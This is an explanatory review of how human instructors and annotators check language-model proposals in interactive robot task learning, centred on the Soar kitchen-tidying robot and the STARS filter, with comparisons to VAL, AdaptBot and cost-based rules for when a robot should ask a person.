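# Human feedback and annotation as a check on language model outputs in interactive learning systems

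## Language models as a source of knowledge for systems that learn from people

An interactive learning system is a robot or software agent that learns from a person while it is in use, such as a household robot whose owner shows it where the plates go. Some of these systems also draw on a large language model (LLM), a large neural network that learns from great quantities of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Each output, which may be a goal, fact, label or plan, is a proposal that the system might store or act on. Because many proposals are wrong, designers often have a person confirm each one before the system uses it. The value of that check depends on how many errors the person catches, how much of their time it takes, and whether a program could have caught the same errors alone.

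The central case is interactive task learning, in which a person teaches an agent a new task while using it, through instructions, corrections and answers to the agent's questions. In *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, Wray, Taatgen and colleagues count an activity as a task if it has a goal, takes several separate steps, lasts minutes to hours and can be explained or demonstrated by a person. Washing the dishes is a task by these criteria, but daydreaming is not because it has no goal. They define interaction as a two-way exchange, which excludes a robot that learns from an instructional video and a program that masters a video game by playing it alone.

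*Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes teaching a simulated robot to tidy an office kitchen, which will serve as the running example. The robot has one arm and can recognise and pick up every object it needs to move, but at the start it does not know where anything belongs. To finish, it must meet 35 conditions: 30 objects in their proper places and five doors and drawers shut. An object's type does not determine where it goes. A mug on the table goes into the dishwasher or the sink, while a glass in the dish rack goes into the cupboard, and the robot cannot see which dishes are clean.

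### Why designers turned to language models

A human instructor can supply all of this knowledge. With the instructor as its only source, the robot met all 35 conditions, but it needed 76 instructions totaling 757 words for one small kitchen. A planner (a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) can easily replace some of these instructions. Given a goal such as ketchup in the fridge, it can work out that a one-armed robot should open the door before picking up the bottle. Adding a planner cut the count to 40 instructions, but those still took 603 words. The planner replaced the short commands, but the instructor still had to describe the goals in long sentences, because search cannot discover that ketchup belongs in the fridge.

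Wray, Kirk and Laird (2021) argue in *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents* that instruction is tedious when the agent needs everything explained, and that a language model holds much of the everyday knowledge the teacher would have to explain. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* that an LLM's common sense makes agents built around it less dependent on human annotation and trial and error. According to Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *EgoAsk*, a person teaching a household robot unprompted also has to decide which facts will be useful later, keep track of what the robot has yet to learn, recall habits so familiar that they go unmentioned, and avoid explaining the same thing twice.

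Asking a model, by contrast, is cheap. All the queries in the kitchen robot experiment together cost less than ten dollars. The robot filled in a template that opened with a worked example (a package addressed to Gary, which belongs in Gary's office) and ended with the current task, the room and the object in view. For a plastic bottle on the counter, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, returned the goal of having the bottle in the recycling bin and two steps for getting it there.

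The model's answers were far less dependable than the instructor's. When Kirk and colleagues let the robot act on the model's most likely goal without asking anyone, it met 19 of the 35 conditions, or 54%. Three of the failures came from goals that included closing a bin with no lid, three from putting empty bottles and cans in the fridge, and two from putting things in the cupboard that belonged in the pantry. Another answer was to put a dirty mug in the cupboard. Current models are much stronger than GPT-3 and would do better on many of these, but they would still have trouble with the empty can if nothing in the prompt showed that it was empty. Wray and colleagues had already pointed out that a language model can offer general knowledge, but not knowledge of the agent's present surroundings, its body or its plans.

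Before language models became a source of knowledge for agents that learn from people, designers could omit checks on what the agents were told. Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023), in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, recall that their earlier agent treated the instructor's words as accurate, understandable and consistent with the instructor's preferences. None of these assumptions holds reliably for a language model's replies.

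### Three senses in which a proposal can be right

A goal proposed by a language model can be right in one sense and wrong in another. For example, the goal that a can of beans is in the cupboard may be true in general, since cupboards are a normal place for canned food and the sink is not. It may be workable for a particular robot if the robot can interpret the sentence, the room has a cupboard and the arm can open it. The person using the robot may still not want the beans there, since they might keep them in the pantry.

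Kirk and colleagues, whose work supplied the beans example, divide workability more finely: the agent has to parse the answer, connect its words to things it perceives, and be able to carry it out with the body it has. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) call an answer viable when it passes these tests, and situationally relevant when it also matches the user's preferences. The answer about the lidless bin was not viable. Putting things in the cupboard that should have been in the pantry was viable but did not match the user's preferences. The empty cans are harder to classify, because drinks do belong in the fridge and the robot could put the cans there, but any householder would have objected.

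Most of the early failures were responses that the agent could not use. In a kitchen with 35 objects, Kirk and colleagues found that over 70% of the responses their agent drew from GPT-3 were not viable for it. This figure reflects the robot's limits as much as the model's, because the agent's language processing was modest and a sensible sentence that it could not parse counted as a failure. The agent can find faults of this kind without help by running its parser on the sentence, looking for the cupboard, and checking its stored knowledge of whether it can grab a dish rack.

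Nor does general truth require the householder. A reference book or any competent adult can confirm that milk goes in the fridge.

Common sense is a weaker guide to what a particular household wants, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. In *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) collected 100 pairs of a kitchen picture and an item from 74 real kitchens. The people who supplied the pairs marked where each item was actually kept. Three annotators then picked the most likely place from the drawers and cabinets in each picture, which numbered about 19. They were right 27%, 36% and 38% of the time. A pipeline that described the kitchen in words and asked GPT-4 was right 23% of the time, and random choice 6%. The set leaned towards bottle openers, food containers, painkillers and screwdrivers, so results might have been better for plates and pans. Still, annotators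 with ordinary common sense were wrong about two times in three because they didn't know where somebody else kept the item. A stronger model looking at the same picture could at best make a better guess.

Several systems learn a household's habits by watching, without ever asking the user. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) train a small model for each user and home on a few earlier arrangements, and consult a language model only for placements about which the small model is uncertain. Their method did better than earlier methods based on language models on two benchmarks, one built from real users' arrangements and one new. A language model generated the users' preferences in the new benchmark, and Collin and Ayub warn against treating it as validated human data. They also explain why common sense is not enough: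 one person keeps everything in view to avoid forgetting it, while another displays loved objects and hides the rest. Hu and colleagues add that a robot may generalise wrongly even from examples the user has given it.

Watching can therefore reduce the number of questions the system needs to ask, perhaps by a lot. But the earlier arrangements it observes are also the person's choices, and what it infers from them about a new object is still a prediction that the person can overrule. In this sense, only a person can settle what is wanted, though a distracted person may approve the wrong cupboard.

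### Instructors, annotators and what becomes of their answers

Instructors and annotators do most of the checking. An instructor teaches the agent and answers its questions while it works. An annotator is paid to judge or label outputs in batches, away from the running system. A reviewer is anyone in either role who checks a proposal.

The agent turns an instructor's answer into task knowledge. In the kitchen, it asks whether the goal for a glass in the dish rack is that the glass is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed. If the instructor says yes, the agent turns the sentence into a conditional goal for glasses, plans how to reach it and acts. The agent runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed framework of memories and decision procedures. Sumers and colleagues describe Soar as keeping facts in a semantic memory, rules for behaviour in a procedural memory and past experience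 in an episodic memory. After the task, the agent reviews its steps, and Soar compiles them into new procedural rules. The next time a glass is in the rack, the agent puts it away without querying the language model or asking anyone. The instructor's one answer can therefore keep guiding the agent's behaviour for as long as the rules stay in memory.

An annotator's answer usually becomes a label in a dataset. Levi Richter and colleagues hired three freelancers to mark the most likely container for items in public kitchen photographs, used the majority answer where two agreed, and kept 6,500 labelled pairs for developing their system. Annotators' answers can also be used to grade systems. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, gathered arrangements from 72 users, then had 108 online raters rank competing models' placements by how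 well they fitted the user's preferences. Those raters were in a weaker position than an instructor because they were judging someone else's preferences, but 108 raters can grade far more output than one householder would be willing to.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) uses a language model to draft a robot's safety rules before the robot goes into use. The model has to cite the sentences in the source text that support each rule, and a human expert then confirms that the formal rule captures what the text means. The expert's approval adds the rule to a permanent knowledge base, as an instructor's approval does, but the expert works ahead of time and judges whether the rule is correct, not what a particular household prefers.

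Developers can also use annotators' judgements to train the language model itself. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, such that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A scores one point higher. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Because this training combines all the annotators' choices in the model's weights, it changes what the model tends to propose in every kitchen and is unsuitable for recording a fact about one household, such as where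 it keeps its beans.

### Errors of the check, and the kinds of check available

A checker, whether a person or a program, can pass a wrong proposal (false acceptance) or turn down a right one (false rejection). In the kitchen experiment, a false rejection made more work for the instructor, because the agent offered its next suggestion and, after three refusals, the instructor had to state the goal in full. A false acceptance puts the mug in the wrong place and may also leave behind a rule that puts it there every time.

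The harm a given rate of reviewer error does depends on the quality of the proposals. If a model makes 100 proposals, 30 might be right, which is about the share of goals that the kitchen instructor approved when a planner handled the actions. A reviewer who errs one time in ten, on right and wrong proposals alike, rejects 3 of the right ones and accepts 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so the system stores 34 goals, about one in five of them wrong. If 90 of the 100 proposals are right, the system stores 82 with the same reviewer, one of which is wrong. This is a strong reason to filter proposals before a person sees them, as STARS, the later version of the kitchen agent, does.

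Kirk and colleagues group the ways of verifying a language model's answers into three families. In the first, response sampling, the system asks the model the same question several times and compares the replies. In the second, the system consults another source of knowledge, such as a planner that tests whether the robot can reach the goal, or a second language model that looks for faults. Both are automated, since neither needs a person at the time. The third is human feedback and annotation. Sampling may expose an answer that the model gives only occasionally, and a planner may expose one that the robot cannot carry out, but getting the answer "cupboard" ten times does not show whether a particular householder uses the pantry instead. The families can also be combined. Kirk and colleagues cite 2023 work by Diao and colleagues that ranks a model's answers by a measure of uncertainty and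 then has people annotate responses for further exploration.

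## Having an instructor confirm what the model proposes

The kitchen robot is the best-documented case of an instructor checking a language model's proposals one at a time. Kirk and colleagues, at the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, ran two experiments on it. GPT-3 proposed the goals in both, and in the later one GPT-4 chose among them. Both models are now far behind the best available, so the completion rates are out of date. The counts of what the instructor typed, approved and refused are still useful, because readers can use them to work out how much effort the check took and how much it helped.

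### Yes or no instead of a sentence

In the 2022 experiment, the agent prompted GPT-3 for up to three different goals for each object. The first prompt was run at temperature zero, where the model almost always returns its most probable reply, and the agent then raised the temperature to get other replies. It ranked the goals by the average probability the model had assigned to their words and presented them to the instructor one by one as yes/no questions. The instructor was prompted to type a goal only after rejecting them all.

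Asking the instructor to confirm proposals could go wrong, as it did with a ceramic plate on the table. The agent first proposed that the plate should be in the cupboard. The instructor said no, because a plate on the table might be dirty and the robot could not tell. The second proposal had the plate in the dishwasher and the dishwasher running, but the instructor wanted to load everything before starting it. The third had the plate in a sink full of water, but the robot could not parse that phrase or work a tap. The instructor then typed a 22-word sentence saying that the plate goes in the dishwasher and the dishwasher is closed, so for this object the language model had only added three questions for the instructor to answer.

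Over the whole kitchen task, the model did save the instructor effort. Adding it to the planner cut the instructor's words from 603 to 360, and the robot still met all 35 conditions. Every run needed 14 instructions, totaling 76 words, to name the task and its parts. That includes the run with nobody to answer questions, in which the robot met just over half of the conditions. Besides these instructions, the instructor typed 26 sentences without the model, averaging 20 words each. With the model, the instructor typed only 13 sentences but also answered 43 yes/no questions, 30 of them with "no".

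The second and third proposals seem to have helped little. When the agent used only GPT-3's first answer, it was acceptable about 53% of the time. When the agent could offer up to three, the instructor approved one for about half of the goals. Kirk and colleagues explain that the model's replies to the same prompt tended to be similar, so an instructor who rejected one often rejected others too.

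They measured how relevant the model's replies were by the acceptance rate, the share of yes answers. It was 30% in the run just described. In another run, the agent had no planner and asked the instructor to confirm each action as well as each goal, and the acceptance rate rose to 59%. The model was much better at actions than at goals, getting 96% right on the first try, so the extra questions were mostly easy. But the instructor had to answer 88 questions instead of 43, and typed almost as many words as before (348). A system can raise its acceptance rate by asking about things it already gets right, so the rate is a poor measure of effort unless it is reported with the number of questions.

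### How STARS filters proposals before asking

The later agent, STARS, was meant to stop proposals like the sink full of water from reaching the instructor. Kirk and colleagues call a goal viable if the agent can use it. A viable goal is reasonable if it would suit some user, and situationally relevant if it matches the preferences of this particular user.

Only 13% of GPT-3's raw replies were situationally relevant for tidying the kitchen, 14% for storing groceries and 5% for organising an office. An agent that showed them to the instructor in no particular order would need to ask about eight questions per object in the kitchen and 20 in the office. STARS (Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection) sorts the replies before showing them to the instructor.

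A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. STARS starts from the most probable reply. Wherever the chosen token had a probability below 90%, STARS substitutes each alternative with a probability above 5% and has the model finish the sentence from there. This is a form of beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. GPT-3's most probable goal was that the mug is in the dishwasher and the dishwasher is turned on. In that reply, the token "dish" had a probability of 48%, "cup" 27% and "cabinet" 21%, so STARS also followed the branches that led to the cupboard and the cabinet. STARS ignored the sink, at 2%. Repeating this on the new sentences, to a limited depth, produced 13 different goals.

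The agent then simulates trying to use each goal, with the same language processing and knowledge of objects it relies on when it acts. Nine of the 13 goals failed. The agent did not know the word "started", which one goal applied to the dishwasher, and could not interpret a dish rack being tidy. It could not see a cabinet in the kitchen. One goal involved putting the dish rack into the cupboard, but the agent knew it could not pick up a dish rack. The remaining four goals put the mug in the cupboard or the dishwasher, with or without closing the door.

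This filter also makes mistakes. The most probable of the 13 goals was for the mug to be in the cabinet with the cabinet closed. The agent rejected it because it knew of no object in the room called a cabinet, though many people would call that kitchen's cupboard one. The error did no harm here because the search had also found the cupboard.

STARS next tries to repair the goals it has rejected, which it can do if the fault is an unknown word, an object it cannot see, or something the robot or the object cannot do. It sends GPT-3 an example of a similar correction in another task, followed by the failed goal and a short statement of the problem, such as that it cannot see a cabinet. It searches the replies as before and tests the results, making at most two attempts at a repair. Repairs for the mug mostly produced goals the agent already had, but they added two viable ones: putting the mug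 in a drawer and having it in the dish rack, where it already was.

Leaving the mug in the dish rack had the highest average probability of the six viable goals. Words that repeat the prompt are easy to predict, whether or not they make a sensible goal. STARS therefore gave GPT-4 the numbered list and asked which goal was the most reasonable, and GPT-4 picked the mug being in the cupboard with the cupboard closed. The agent asked the instructor to confirm this, and the instructor said yes. If the instructor had said no, the agent would have removed that option and asked GPT-4 to choose again. After five rejections, or once the options ran out, it would have asked the instructor to type the goal.

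By then the instructor no longer has to consider whether the robot can see a cabinet or lift a dish rack. Kirk and colleagues describe this as relying on the instructor only for knowledge that must come from a person.

### What the filter saved

The STARS experiment covered three tasks. The kitchen task now had 35 objects and 40 conditions to meet, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the 2022 experiment. In the other two, the robot had to store 15 groceries and clear 12 things from an office desk. The baseline in the table is the agent's earlier method, which prompted GPT-3 for a few replies at different temperatures and did not use the filter.

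| | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion without an instructor, baseline | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Completion without an instructor, STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Completion with an instructor, both methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructor's words, baseline | 403 | 92 | 184 |
| Instructor's words, STARS | 127 | 44 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate, baseline | 33% | 62% | 18% |
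| Acceptance rate, STARS | 69% | 94% | 73% |

The kitchen's word counts again include 14 instructions, totaling 76 words, that name the task and its parts. With STARS, the instructor gave 65 instructions in 127 words. Subtracting the naming instructions leaves 51 one-word answers, with 35 yes (one for each object) and 16 no, and no typed goals. The same subtraction leaves the baseline with 64 yes/no answers and 14 typed goals, which took 263 words. STARS therefore reduced the remaining words from 327 to 51, or by 84%, compared with 68% when the naming words are included.

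Nearly all of that reduction came from the instructor typing fewer sentences. The number of yes/no questions fell much less, from 64 to 51. The pattern was the same for the groceries, on a smaller scale. The instructor answered 16 questions and typed no goals with STARS, compared with 21 questions and two typed goals without it. STARS also failed on one object in the office, and the instructor had to type its goal.

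Kirk and colleagues also tested STARS with some of its parts switched off. Searching for more replies did not help by itself. It left the groceries unchanged and lowered the kitchen from 52.5% to 50% and the office from 35.7% to 21.4%, since the agent had more replies to choose from but no better way of choosing. Adding the internal simulation and repair raised the three tasks to 77.5%, 77.8% and 64.3%. Letting GPT-4 make the final choice then brought the groceries and the office above 90% but did not improve the kitchen. The extra querying used more tokens, though the increase was modest in absolute terms. In the kitchen, the number sent to and received from the models rose from about 41,000 to 140,000.

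Without an instructor, STARS met 31 of the 40 kitchen conditions, so the instructor's 51 answers corrected nine failures. For the groceries, 16 answers corrected one failure, and in the office, 15 answers and a typed sentence also corrected one. Most of the yes answers approved goals that the agent would have pursued anyway. They were still useful if nobody could tell beforehand which goals were wrong, especially since the agent turns each goal into lasting rules. But once a filter is this good, asking about every object requires many answers to find the last few errors, so a rule for when to ask becomes more valuable.

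### Why three sentences of context nearly replaced the instructor

GPT-4's choices did not help in the kitchen because it lacked some facts. Every goal that STARS pursued there without an instructor was at least reasonable, meaning that some household would have wanted it. The failures came from choices like whether a mug on the counter belonged in the sink or the cupboard, which depended on whether the mug was dirty. The robot could not perceive this, and GPT-4 had no way of knowing that the experiment treated dishes on the table or counter as dirty.

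Kirk and colleagues then added three sentences to GPT-4's instructions, telling it to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, that bottles and cans were empty, and that non-perishable food belonged in the pantry. Completion without an instructor rose from 77.5% (31 conditions) to 92.5% (37 conditions). The added context helped this much because the search and repair steps had already found at least one situationally relevant goal for each of the 35 objects, so GPT-4 only had to choose the right one. The baseline had found such a goal for only 15 objects.

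The three sentences, 23 words in total, corrected six failures, while the instructor's 51 answers corrected nine. The sentences also apply more widely, because one about non-perishable food covers any such food bought later, while a yes about crackers covers only crackers.

The comparison somewhat overstates how much the sentences help, because the researchers wrote them after studying what had gone wrong. An ordinary user would have to guess which facts the robot lacked, and might explain at length where the milk goes but never mention that the cans are empty. A person also had to supply the context. But the comparison does show that some of what looked like personal preference in the kitchen was ordinary information about the room. A robot that could see that a mug was dirty or feel that a can was empty would not have to ask. It would still have to learn from the household that crackers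 belong in the pantry and not the cupboard, because that is a preference.

### What the 100% figure measures

Every run with an instructor, in both experiments, scored 100%. This includes the office run in which the instructor refused 23 of the baseline's 28 proposals, so the score is weak evidence of how good the proposals were. The result follows almost directly from how Kirk and colleagues defined success. They scored each run by whether objects ended up where the user wanted them, and the instructor answered questions from the same set of preferences. They had fixed these preferences in advance, with five kitchen objects for each of seven destinations, and assumed a single user who applied them consistently. An instructor who refuses every goal that differs from the list, and types the right one when the proposals run out, will finish with the right goals however bad the model is.

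The result does show that the rest of the system worked. The agent understood the goals that the instructor typed, its planner found ways to reach them, and the rules it learned were correct. When the researchers gave the agent each task a second time, it finished the task from a two-word command alone. This matters in practice because a robot that needed the same 51 answers every evening would be of little use.

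The experiments do not show how often a person would give the wrong answer. A tired instructor might approve putting a dirty plate in the cupboard, which would bring the score below 100%. Filtering should reduce this risk as well as the instructor's effort. In the kitchen, the instructor had to reject 43 wrong proposals from the baseline and 16 from STARS. If the instructor had mistakenly approved one in ten of these, the system would have stored about four wrong goals with the baseline and one or two with STARS.

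Both experiments took place in simulation, although the group had run earlier versions of the agent on four physical robots. In 2022, Kirk and colleagues took their figures from Soar's internal model of the kitchen, then confirmed in a robot simulator that the agent could do the task with what it had learned. Simulation is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can interpret a goal and learn from it, but these tests don't cover dropped glasses, misidentified jars, or whether an instructor would stay patient while a slow arm opens the fridge.

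Most conditions also had only one run. Kirk and colleagues repeated only STARS without an instructor, which they ran ten times on each task. Kitchen completion stayed between 75% and 80%, and the standard deviation was about two percentage points on every task. The researchers attribute this stability to the model's fixed probabilities and to the agent's prompts, which were identical from run to run. The procedure is therefore stable on these objects, but the repeated runs did not test how much the results would change in another kitchen or with a user who keeps cereal on the counter.

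### Words as a measure of effort

Kirk and colleagues could not measure the user's effort directly, so they estimated it from the number of instructions, the number of words and the acceptance rate. Anyone can repeat a word count, and it distinguishes typing a 20-word goal from typing "yes", which a count of instructions would treat as equal. In 2022, adding the model reduced the number of instructions only from 76 with full instruction to 70, but it halved the number of words.

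However, the count covers only what the instructor types. The question about the mug is 22 words long. If the others were similar, the instructor in the STARS kitchen read about 1,100 words of questions and typed 51 words in reply. Reading is faster than composing, and a person who knows where the mugs go can answer quickly, but the questions still take time and attention that the figure of 127 words leaves out. The saving looks smaller when the questions are included. By the same estimate, the baseline's 64 questions came to about 1,400 words, so STARS cut the instructor's typing by far more than their reading.

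Words also don't capture how a question feels to answer, which Hu and colleagues measured by asking people. Their 18 participants taught a robot about household objects through smart glasses while tidying a laboratory furnished as a home. Each person tidied three sets of five objects. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, in another the robot asked questions as they worked, and in the other it saved its questions until they finished. In both questioning rounds, the robot sought the same kind of information and asked at most three questions per object. After each round, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and nine further items about the burdens of teaching.

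Overall workload did not differ significantly between the rounds, but some specific burdens did. Participants found it easier to keep track of what the robot still needed to know when it asked the questions. They also had less trouble recalling the circumstances of an object when the questions came during the task than afterwards. A word count would show little of this, since the two questioning rounds asked for the same information. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, though some said these interrupted them.

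The study was small, and participants had to treat the laboratory as their home and the objects as their own, so they may have invented some of the habits they described. It also used open questions, such as what the person usually drinks from a cup, which take more thought to answer than yes-or-no questions. Still, the results suggest that the next experiment with an agent like STARS should give real users a questionnaire and measure how long each answer takes, as well as how many words they use.

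### Later systems

No published study appears to have repeated the instructor experiment with a stronger model. Soar's *Publications* list, which runs to 2026, includes later papers by the same researchers on design patterns for language model agents and on conflicts between operational constraints, but no title suggests a repeat. One of the later papers, *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024), used models for a different task that people normally do themselves, translating a plain description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system could use.

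Work on teaching has continued. The May 2025 Soar workshop programme (Soar, 2025) includes talks on adding interactive task learning to a new household agent, connecting language models to Soar, and learning to make breakfast. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a design in which the language model translates between the user and a Soar agent and supplies common sense, while the agent does the reasoning. At that point, the project had done little to connect the model to this particular agent.

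A current model would probably produce far fewer unviable goals, particularly if its prompt listed the objects in the room and the words the agent knows. It might also notice the dirty mug in a photograph. A household's own habits are harder to infer. Hu and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still hold that models that take in images and text cannot reliably tell from an object's appearance whose it is or where it belongs. The right answer may also be to leave an object out, but the kitchen robot looked for a destination for everything. Collin and Ayub's system makes this a separate decision, called abstention, in which it determines whether an object belongs in the room at all before choosing a surface for it.

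The closest test of human input with a newer model is *AdaptBot* (Singh, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), from another group. It used GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 to write the steps for 30 cooking tasks and 12 cleaning tasks in simulation. The agent checks the steps against a knowledge graph, a store of facts about the objects around it and what it can do with them. If the steps call for a skillet and the graph contains only a pan, the agent substitutes the pan. If it cannot resolve a mismatch, or an action fails, it prompts the model again with a description of the problem. A person steps in only if the problem persists. They may say that the agent has mistaken one object for another or that the object does not exist. They may also confirm that the object exists and describe it, for example by saying that an onion is edible and can be fried. The agent adds what it learns to the graph.

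Adding a person made a large difference. With GPT-4o, the success rate on cooking was 45% for the model alone, 57% with the graph and 91% with the graph and a person. On cleaning it was 42%, 44% and 76%. Each comparison started from the same model output, so differences in the first draft do not explain the gains. Like Kirk and colleagues, Singh and colleagues assumed that the person's input was accurate, but they had other people judge success. They recruited 18 evaluators with relevant expertise who had not helped to design the system, and at least three of them scored each output from 0 to 20. This makes their evaluation a better test than the one in which the kitchen robot scored 100%, and it may partly explain why their success rates are lower. They did not measure the person's effort, so it is unknown how much work the improvement took.

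With human help, the older GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4o, reaching a success rate of 92% on cooking and 99% on cleaning, although it had trailed GPT-4o on both without help. During the cleaning tasks, human input added five objects or other entries to the knowledge graph with GPT-3.5 and only one with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 may have done better because it made more errors that the agent could detect, which would have led the agent to ask more questions and learn more from the answers. If so, GPT-4o's remaining errors were mostly ones that matched the graph and caused no visible failure, so the agent had no reason to ask about them. The kitchen robot asked about every goal, so it would have caught such errors if its instructor answered correctly.

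## Choosing what to ask and when to ask

The kitchen robot asked its instructor a yes/no question about every goal, and tidying one kitchen took 51 answers. Designers can reduce the instructor's work by choosing questions whose answers give more information, and by asking only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption.

### Four forms of question

A system can ask for a yes or no, a choice from a list, an explanation in words, or a demonstration. In the first two cases, the answer is one of k possibilities and carries at most log2 k bits of information, which is one bit for a yes or no and three bits for a choice among eight options. It carries less if some answers are likelier than others. If the person says yes with probability p, a yes/no answer carries −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits on average. The instructor approved 94% of the kitchen robot's grocery proposals, so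 each answer carried an average of 0.33 bits, and this average would fall further if better proposals raised the approval rate.

Each confirmation is easy to answer, but answering many takes effort. *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2024) describes an agent that learns tasks from typed instructions. A GPT model splits each instruction into steps and matches every step to an action the agent already has. If nothing matches, VAL asks how to do the step and processes the explanation the same way, until every step is either moving somewhere or pressing a key. An early misreading can spoil everything built on it, so VAL shows the user each result to approve or correct.

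Twelve people taught VAL to make onion soup in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. They approved 93% of its splits into steps and 88% of the objects it chose. They also approved 82% of its matches to known actions with GPT-3.5 and 97% with GPT-4. Nine of the 12 taught the complete task, and software crashes stopped two of the others. *Improving Interface Design in Interactive Task Learning for Hierarchical Tasks* (Zhou and MacLellan, 2024) later found in the logs that people had answered an average of 45 confirmations to make one soup. One participant found the checks helpful but said it was "tedious to answer them all the time". All 12 had a lot of programming experience, so other users might have had more trouble.

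A program could have answered many of these questions. Lawley and MacLellan tested a check in which a GPT model turns the matched action back into a sentence and judges whether it means the same as the user's instruction. The check passed 79% of the matches that users had approved and only 1% of those they had rejected. They estimate that it could remove about four-fifths of the confirmations for this step. Based on their approval rates, the share would be lower, about 65% with GPT-3.5 and 77% with GPT-4, because some matches were wrong and would still have needed a person.

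A list can settle in one answer what might otherwise take several yes/no questions. With STARS, the kitchen instructor said no 16 times before reaching an acceptable goal for every object. Had the robot listed all its viable goals for each object, 35 choices would have been enough, though the instructor would have had more to read each time. The main risk with a list is that it omits the right answer and the person picks the closest option. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) guards against a similar error by a model that picks from such a list, by always including "none of the above" among its options.

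A user who explains something in words can tell the agent things its designer never thought to list. When VAL asks how to clean a cup, the answer may be a whole procedure. But the user has to compose that answer and the agent has to interpret it. Five of the 12 participants typed code-like commands such as make(onion, pot), apparently because VAL reported what it had learned in that format. Zhou and MacLellan found that VAL parsed these commands poorly.

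Demonstrations suit skills that people can perform more easily than they can describe. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 people teach a simulated racing car to drive. Half gave only demonstrations, using a gamepad, while the other half could also type instructions, such as to stay in the middle of the road. A language model turned the instructions into the structure of the driving program, for example by making the target speed depend on the sharpness of the next bend. The demonstrations then set the program's numerical values.

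Both groups' cars did about equally well on the track they had trained on. But the people who could also give instructions used much less demonstration, averaging 5,455 steps compared with 9,699. If these are simulation steps, which run at 25 a second, that is about three and a half minutes of driving instead of six and a half. Their cars also did better on ten new tracks, averaging about 8 points faster on a speed measure (both groups scored about 50 on the training track). A demonstration records steering and pedals many times a second, but it includes the driver's mistakes as well as the intended behaviour. The instructions helped the system tell them apart.

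Participants typed about 55 tokens of instructions each. The groups with and without instructions rated the system's usability almost identically. Sessions averaged 36 minutes with instructions and 28 without. This difference was not statistically significant, but with 17 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference. Most participants had little or no experience developing AI, so they resembled household robot owners more than VAL's programmers did.

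### Questions whose answers would change the plan

A question can be informative and still waste the person's time. If a household washes every mug left on the counter, asking whether a particular mug is dirty may give the robot a full bit of information, but the robot will put the mug in the dishwasher either way.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built a planner for search-and-rescue drones that skips questions whose answers would not change the route. The drone may be unsure whether it can pass through smoke, a net or a fire. The planner first finds the best route under each combination of answers and ignores any object that never affects the choice. It then searches for the sequence of questions that determines the route with the lowest total penalty, adding one penalty for each interruption and another for each object the person has to assess.

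Suppose that each interruption has a cost of 3 and each object asked about adds 1. Asking about the fire and the net together has a total cost of 5. Asking about the fire alone has a cost of 4, and asking about the net later adds another 4 if the first answer doesn't settle the route. If the first answer settles the route with probability s, the average cost of asking separately is 4 + 4(1 − s), which is less than 5 only when s is above 75%. Fang and colleagues report that their planner cut the total cost of interaction by 51.9% compared with the baselines, and that every task still succeeded. The planner computes a cost for every combination of "passable", "blocked" and "unknown", so the method suits plans with only a few doubtful objects.

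### Weighing the price of a question

A cost-based rule compares the expected cost of asking with the expected cost of acting alone. Pathak and Krishna (2026) apply this rule in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* to a robot arm that has just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. They set the cost of the right repair, a single retry, at 1 and the cost of a question at 3. A wrong repair adds 10 because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

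Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. If it acts alone, the expected cost is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

If it asks, it pays for the question, and after a useless reply it falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost is

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The expected losses from acting and asking are equal when 8.5p = 5, or p = 0.588, where p is the probability that the robot is right. If the robot is right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. If it is right 80% of the time, its expected loss is 3.0 from acting and 4.8 from asking, so it should act.

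The threshold falls quickly as questions become more expensive:

| Price of a question | Ask if accuracy is below | The same, if the person were always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 10 | never ask | never ask |

If a question carries a penalty of c and a wrong repair carries a penalty of w, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1 − (c/w + 0.05)/0.85. The threshold depends on the size of c relative to w. Even if questions carried no penalty, a robot that is right more than 94% of the time should not ask, since about 6% of the person's usable answers are wrong.

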